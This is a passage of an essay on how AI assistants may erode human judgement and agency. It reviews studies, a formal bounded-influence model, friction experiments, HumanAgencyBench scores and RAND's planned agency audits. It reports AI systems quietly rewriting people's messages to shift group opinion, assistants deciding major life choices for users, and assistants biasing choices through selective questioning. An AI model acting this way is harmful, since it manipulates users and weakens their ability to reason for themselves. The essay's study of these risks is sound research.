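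Even people who kept their own judgement might have trouble getting their views across. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who exchange opinions through an AI system that slightly changes what they say. If the changes favour one side of an issue, the bias can grow as people form opinions from one another's altered messages. For example, the system might turn a woman's angry letter about her mother's care home into a calm request for better staffing before anyone reads it.

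Still, the loss would be permanent only if it were almost total. Abolitionists began as a small minority and changed the minds of people who had grown up with slavery. One religious community that refused to use AI, or one country that taught its children differently, might preserve enough judgement to help everyone else recover. The danger would be much greater if almost everyone relied on the same few systems and those who didn't could no longer influence schools, courts or governments. This is possible, but neither the convergence in the models nor the WildChat data shows that it is happening.

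### Writing, print and television

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warns that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Print later spread witch-hunting manuals as well as scientific books. Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone* (2000) blamed television for part of the decline in American civic life. Each technology changed what people believed and cared about, but people could still argue about whether the change was good.

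This record is a strong reason to doubt that a new influence on values must be catastrophic. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier technologies carried ideas between people, while AI could replace the people who produce and judge them. *The social consequences of AI delegation* adds that print took generations to change public opinion and left records that historians could examine, whereas AI may change opinion within years through private conversations. But these differences show only that the past is an imperfect guide. Television viewers still had to decide what to think of the news, and people who use an AI assistant can still decide for themselves if they choose to.

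Researchers could test the comparison with older technologies by using differences in when schools, employers or countries adopt AI assistants, much as economists have compared places that got television at different times. They should measure whether people can weigh a new fact against their own values, not just whether their opinions change, because print changes opinions too. The comparison would seem sound if early adopters did as well as late ones after ten years, and too reassuring if they did worse and the gap kept growing.

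### Whether people adapt

People learned to ignore spam, and many now distrust what they see on social media. Kulveit and colleagues call such defences "cultural antibodies", and worry that AI will produce new dangers faster than societies can develop defences against them. They may underestimate how quickly people learn from obvious mistakes, but mistakes about how to live are rarely obvious.

To test whether people are adapting, researchers would have to follow the same users for years and, with their consent, occasionally give them questionable advice about values. If people are adapting, experienced users would question the advice more than they did as beginners, and people who started later would learn to do so faster. The rise in potentially disempowering Claude conversations during 2025 is at most slight evidence against adaptation, because the cause of the rise is unknown.

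*Solipsistic Superintelligence* argues against waiting for proof of harm, because a technology may be too entrenched to change easily by the time its effects are undeniable. That is a good reason to start such studies early, but it isn't evidence of what they would find.

### Rival systems

Companies could build assistants with different outlooks, and people could choose between them. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) considers how models could diverge if people with different politics choose different ones and each model learns from its own users. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that several local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, reliably improved what a society learned. They found that replacing these with a single global system made learning worse on at least one topic.

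The present market offers less variety than that. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, three companies supplied an estimated 88 percent of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in late 2025. *Solipsistic Superintelligence* cites evidence that models trained on pooled human preferences give similar answers. Researchers could settle much of this question by asking competing models and their users the same questions about values every year and checking whether the models' answers, and the users' answers, were diverging.

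But competition between AI assistants protects the variety of people's views better than it protects their judgement. If ten people follow ten different assistants, they may hold ten different views, and none of them may be able to explain why. Competition would help them recover their judgement if they compared the assistants' reasons and sometimes changed their minds, but it would do little if each person just picked the assistant that agreed with her and stopped thinking about the question.

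### Exposure to unfamiliar values

AI may also introduce people to values they would not otherwise encounter. A boy in a town where everybody expects him to take over the farm can ask an AI what a monk, a nurse or a trade unionist considers a good life, and keep asking until he understands. Before AI, he might have had only his parents and a small library to learn from.

Some early experiments are encouraging. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a study by Shiiku and colleagues in which groups revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. The paper also describes preliminary results from Gaubert and colleagues, who found that networks with both people and AI were less polarized by the end of an experiment. Lower polarization could fit either side of the debate,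 because it can occur when people understand each other better or when they all drift towards the same view.

A better test would randomly give people an assistant that presents several unfamiliar ways of life, an assistant that predicts which one they would like, or no assistant. Months later, researchers could ask them to explain, without using AI, a view they reject and what might make them accept it. If the first group did better than the group with no assistant, AI would have widened their thinking. If the first group could only list more options and still asked which one to choose, AI would have added to what they knew without helping them judge it.

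## Designing and testing systems that protect agency

A developer who wanted to protect the career student's judgement could limit how far an assistant changes what she wants, make her do some of the thinking before it helps, or train it to leave major decisions to her. The developer would also need to test whether the chosen approach worked. Researchers can grade an assistant's replies within days, but they have to follow people for years to learn how those replies affect them.

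### A limit on how far a system may move someone

A ban on all influence would leave an assistant with little to do, as Carroll and colleagues showed. *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, proposes limits on influence instead. Their model has five parts at each time t:

- xₜ, the state of the world.
- θₜ, the person's preferences, in layers that run from passing wants through goals and commitments to values.
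- bₜ, her beliefs about the world.
- aₜ, the AI's action.
- mₜ, the interaction structure, meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input.

The next state of the world, her next preferences and her next beliefs depend on all five:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Carroll and colleagues combine beliefs and preferences in a single cognitive state. Separating them lets a designer treat a false belief differently from a changed value. The model also separates a system's actions, which training determines, from how the system presents them, which designers and institutions control. When Joan's assistant listed care options by price, the order was part of the presentation (m).

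The system tries to improve the person's wellbeing over the sequence of events up to a final time. It can only estimate her wellbeing, so Kanwal and Tran add five constraints, which they call meta-preferences. The system may not adopt a policy that breaks any of them, however much it expects the policy to improve her wellbeing.

| Constraint | Condition | The career student's assistant |
|---|---|---|
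| Inner coherence | Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh, where D_coh measures conflict between layers of her preferences in situation sₜ, and γ can discount later conflict | Probably passes, since she feels little conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl, where D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is with the whole sequence at the end | Passes, since she is glad of it at thirty |
| Bounded influence | Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t, where Δ(t) is her distance from where she would otherwise be | Depends on the comparison |
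| Epistemic integrity | The expected error in beliefs that shape her preferences must not grow | Passes, since it tells her nothing false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | No formula, but the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open | Hardly applies, since it predicts her satisfaction accurately |

Only bounded influence has much chance of stopping this assistant. It compares the policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

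Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

E is the expected preference state under each policy, and d is some measure of distance. Suppose Joan's sense of duty to her father would stay at 60 out of 100 without her assistant, but would fall to 56, 52 and 48 over three months with it. The distances are 4, 8 and 12, which add up to 24. If the influence budget B were 20, the assistant's policy would be inadmissible.

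A designer could fix two weaknesses in the formula. First, Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits Joan's distance from the baseline, so an assistant could move her the whole permitted distance in the first month. Limiting how much Δ can grow from one step to the next would prevent that. Second, the formula compares averages. If an assistant's wording were equally likely to raise Joan's sense of duty by ten points or lower it by ten, Δ would be zero, even though her sense of duty would certainly change. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares whole distributions.

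A third weakness, which is harder to repair, is that Δ only compares the student's preferences with the baseline. If she would have become a nurse with or without her assistant, Δ is zero even if she can no longer think about her future alone. To detect this loss, the model would need a variable for her ability to weigh reasons. Kanwal and Tran come close to one under empowerment, where they ask systems not to narrow a person's "evaluative or epistemic flexibility", but this is the only constraint for which they give no formula.

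Kanwal and Tran's baseline is more practical than inaction. In education, they suggest it could be a human tutor. For the career student, it could be a good careers adviser, whose influence researchers could observe. The proposal addresses how people's values change over time, but it remains a sketch. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the distance measure, the budgets or the division into layers, and they report no test with people.

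### Making the answer harder to take

Other designers try to keep people thinking by adding deliberate obstacles or extra steps (friction). Medicine has long used this method, for example by making doctors name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people who had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong relied on it less. Stricter versions led to better decisions, but people found them less usable.

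*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six kinds of friction. Each of 24 participants wrote eight short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power: one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with each of six altered chatbots. After each paragraph, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt it was their own.

| Condition | Average ownership rating |
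|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.0 |
| Answer visible only while holding down four keys | 3.0 |
| User drafts an answer before the chatbot replies | 3.0 |
| Answer visible for 15 seconds at a time | 3.2 |
| One sentence per reply | 3.4 |
| Prompts of at least 20 words, with replies half as long | 3.9 |
| Questions only, never answers | 4.3 |
| No AI | 4.7 |

The questions-only chatbot also helped people remember what they had written. Later in the session, participants recalled 78 percent of their paragraph if they had used it, compared with 38 percent if they had used the ordinary chatbot and 88 percent if they had written alone. But writing with each altered chatbot took longer, on average, than writing without AI. If the aim is for people to think for themselves about a topic they already know enough about, having them write without a chatbot may work better than redesigning it.

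The chatbot that asked for a draft first was the only one of the six that did not significantly improve recall, which is notable because many people recommend that method. Participants often gave a real opinion, but the chatbot then turned it into finished prose that they could adopt. Chen and Gero suggest that an initial contribution may not be enough if the person has nothing to do afterwards. An assistant that asked the student for her view and then recommended a career might have the same problem.

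People also found ways around the obstacles. One participant reached the minimum prompt length by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written. Others objected to the kind of help they got. One had already chosen a position and wanted facts to support it, but the questions-only chatbot kept asking for more reflection.

The study had only 24 participants, too few to rank the designs reliably. They also had little at stake, and people can feel ownership or control that they don't have. The memory test measured how well participants knew their own paragraphs within about an hour. Nobody tested whether they reasoned better without the chatbot a month later, or whether any of their values changed.

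*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen et al., 2026) proposes another kind of friction, in which several AI systems argue opposing positions, including one that plays devil's advocate, and leave the person to decide between them. It warns that similar models may only appear to disagree. It suggests tracking eye movements, pupil size and brain activity to find out whether users are thinking, but notes that restless eye movements can mean confusion as well as effort. The proposal is untested, and even a perfect measure of effort wouldn't show whether someone could judge the next question without the system.

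### Grading the replies

*HumanAgencyBench* tests assistants instead of people. Sturgeon and colleagues used a language model to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours. A second model, OpenAI's o3, starts each reply at ten points and takes points off for specified faults. The table gives the averages for 25 models that companies released up to August 2025:

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
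|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out a crucial fact | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an odd value that conflicts with an obvious benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major decision and promises to follow it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
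| Maintain social boundaries | Treats the assistant as a friend, mentor or therapist | 33.0% |

In the tests on important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent, OpenAI's 26.1 percent and xAI's 17.8 percent. The typical reply expressed reluctance but still made a recommendation. Scores could also fall from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent on social boundaries, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13 percent. A developer would therefore have to repeat the tests for every new model.

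The researchers later ran 600 of the tests on nine models from 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9 percent overall and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.3 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.2 percent, and the other six, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu, scored between 31 and 42 percent.

They also added a short instruction like those companies give a model before users see it. One version told the model to support users' autonomy, and another told it to follow requests directly and avoid unnecessary caveats. On important decisions, scores were 30 points higher on average with the first instruction than with the second. The difference was 51 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of the difference comes from models simply following the first instruction, which names some of the behaviours under test. Even so, a company building a product on someone else's model can add or remove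 much of this protection with a sentence or two.

The scoring rules are open to dispute. One imaginary user will buy only hexagonal furniture, even if he has to take out a loan for it. An assistant loses points for trying to steer him away from this value with counterarguments he didn't ask for. That seems wrong, since a counterargument gives him something to judge, as Tom's Latin teacher did by arguing with his pupils. Anthropic's models scored lowest on this behaviour, at 25.1 percent, but a model could get a low score by arguing with users as well as by pressuring them.

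People also disagree about what supports agency. In a check with 468 human raters, o3's agreement with their average judgement was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. A single rater's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The researchers therefore describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and discourage developers from maximizing the score. It tests single replies to simulated users, so it can't detect the cumulative effect of many good replies on one person.

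### Auditing how groups decide

The research organization RAND has been working on tests for larger groups. In its *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux said he and his colleagues were developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how a new model would affect human decision-making. Developers already assess whether new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but he said nobody had a comparable way to assess effects on agency.

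The audits draw on a mathematical model that Boudreaux built with Alvin Moon. It uses social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual votes or preferences into decisions. They add AI systems to a group and count the humans and AIs in the coalitions that can settle an outcome. Humans can lose influence when a group automates them out of a decision or when AI systems join the group. They can also keep every vote but lose influence because an AI chooses the options they see. This happened to Joan on a small scale when her assistant's list left out the option of caring for her father herself.

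Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. These numbers are easier to collect than data on people's values, but they can mislead. Suppose an AI advises a council on 100 housing cases and is wrong in 12, and officials correct 10 of those errors. The next year, a better AI is wrong in 4, and they correct all 4. Overrides have fallen by more than half, although the officials now catch every mistake. An auditor would learn more by inserting known errors and counting how many the officials find.

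The audits would follow groups over time, which single-reply tests can't do. They would show whether an official could still judge a housing case without the AI only if the auditor also took it away for a while. They would not show whether the officials had come to care about different things. As of June 2026, RAND was still developing the audits and had reported no results.

### What developers promise

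Developers have published rules for protecting human agency, some of them quite demanding. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues ask the model to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. They also recognize that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society more than one person doing the same. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialized models do not fully fit it.

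The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, prohibited them from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. That rule would not help the career student, whose assistant has no agenda. OpenAI addressed a case closer to hers in an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, which said that ChatGPT shouldn't answer a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the person think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. GPT-5, released the same week, scored 37 percent on the benchmark's tests of important decisions. The score shows that the model needed to improve a lot, but it isn't a fair test of the promise, because OpenAI said the new behaviour would come later.

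Companies also offer optional tools. ChatGPT's study mode, available since July 2025, takes students through problems step by step. In July 2026, Anthropic began testing a dashboard that shows people how they use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), the company built it after users asked when AI suits a task and when to leave it to a human. Users can look back over one to twelve months and see their main topics and the kinds of tasks they bring to Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026). They can also set quiet hours and receive nudges to take a break, but according to Android Authority's *Anthropic's new Claude Reflect is basically Spotify Wrapped crossed with Digital Wellbeing* (2026), the dashboard can also suggest new ways to use Claude.

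Unlike the benchmark, the dashboard follows a person over time, but it tracks her use of Claude rather than her judgement. A count of ten conversations about her career wouldn't show whether Claude gave her verdicts or good arguments. The dashboard may also be least informative where the risk is greatest. According to Anthropic's help page, sensitive or distress-related topics never come first in the summary and never appear with counts or percentages. This is considerate, since few people want to see their distress charted. But a woman who has asked about her failing relationship forty times won't see that count if the system treats the topic as sensitive.

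### One question, answered three ways

Suppose Grace has lived with Paul for nine years. He is kind, but they have little to say to each other. She has a job offer in another city, and he refuses to move. She explains this to an assistant and asks, "Should I leave my partner?"

The assistant could give a verdict: "Yes. You want different lives, and waiting will only make it harder." This saves Grace another month of lying awake. If she has already thought about it for two years, she may want an outside opinion more than anything else. A definite answer also gives her something to disagree with, and she might be appalled by it and realize that she wants to stay. But the assistant has weighed the decision for her after hearing only her side. If she accepts its answer, she may find it hard to explain to Paul, or to herself a year later, why she left.

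The assistant could instead ask questions, such as "What would you miss most after a year?" and "Has Paul told you why he won't move?" Grace would weigh the decision herself, and the second question might lead her to ask Paul, who knows things the assistant doesn't. This takes longer, and she learns no new facts from the assistant. The first question also nudges her towards reasons to stay. If she has already asked herself these questions many times, she may reasonably feel that the assistant is avoiding hers.

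A comparison of considerations would set out what the job offers, what nine years together are worth to her, how each choice would affect her finances, and whether they could live apart for six months before deciding. The last idea may be new to her, so the comparison could widen her options without choosing among them. But four tidy paragraphs can make unequal reasons look equal, and they might hide that she mentioned the job once and her loneliness six times.

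Under the benchmark's rules, the verdict could score at most 2 out of 10, because an assistant loses eight points for making the decision for the user. The questions and the comparison could both score 10 if the assistant also said that the decision was important and hers to make, and suggested talking to someone. A fair comparison without those statements could drop to 4. The scores separate the verdict from the other two responses, but they don't show which of those two would help Grace more. Researchers would have to interview people like her some months later to find out.

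The right answer also depends on the facts. If Grace had written that Paul hits her, a balanced comparison would be a serious mistake. The assistant should instead tell her plainly that she is in danger and how to get help, because a woman who is afraid at home has little freedom to reflect. In the original case, a sensible assistant might offer the comparison, ask one or two questions about what she had stressed, and, if she still wanted its opinion, give it with reasons she could reject.

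### Choosing when someone should think

Grace and most other people might still prefer the verdict. Users in the Claude study tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably. A company that made its assistant ask more questions could lose customers to a competitor that didn't, and the customers who left might be those who relied on the assistant most.

Friction can also be condescending, and a rule that treats everyone as though they had not thought enough will insult many of the people it is meant to help. A family judge who has thought about other people's separations for thirty years doesn't need a chatbot to tell her that ending a relationship is a big decision. Someone with two jobs and a sick child may have thought just as hard and have only ten minutes for the conversation. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who used AI to generate ideas, found that some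 called friction "liberating", while others experienced it only as a hindrance.

A system that adds questions only when a person seems to need them has to judge how well she has thought, and that judgement influences her too. Suppose the assistant questions Grace whenever she leans towards leaving and congratulates her whenever she leans towards staying. Even without giving a verdict, it makes staying much easier to choose. A developer could test for this bias by sending the assistant pairs of messages that differ only in which way the user leans, and checking whether it asks equally searching questions.

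An assistant that slows every major decision equally still gives a small advantage to staying in relationships, jobs and towns, because delay favours whatever happens if the person does nothing. Grace is still living with Paul while she answers the questions, and the job offer will expire. The delay may help people who act rashly but harm those who have put off leaving for years.

The best available response is to let people choose the kind of help they get and tell them what each kind does. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes guidance a person has agreed to from goals someone else imposes on her, and argues that users should be able to choose between a system that supports their long-term development and one that just follows instructions. Many of Chen and Gero's participants similarly wanted questions they could turn on for some tasks and off for others.

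Letting users choose doesn't remove the developer's influence, because many people will keep whatever setting they start with. The people who would gain most from the questions also may not turn them on. The career student might have done so out of curiosity at seventeen, but at thirty she would probably ask her assistant whether she should. A developer could at least ask new users which kind of help they want before they come to depend on one, and ask them again every year. It could also record who turns the questions off and, with their consent, test whether they can still weigh a new fact about their own lives.
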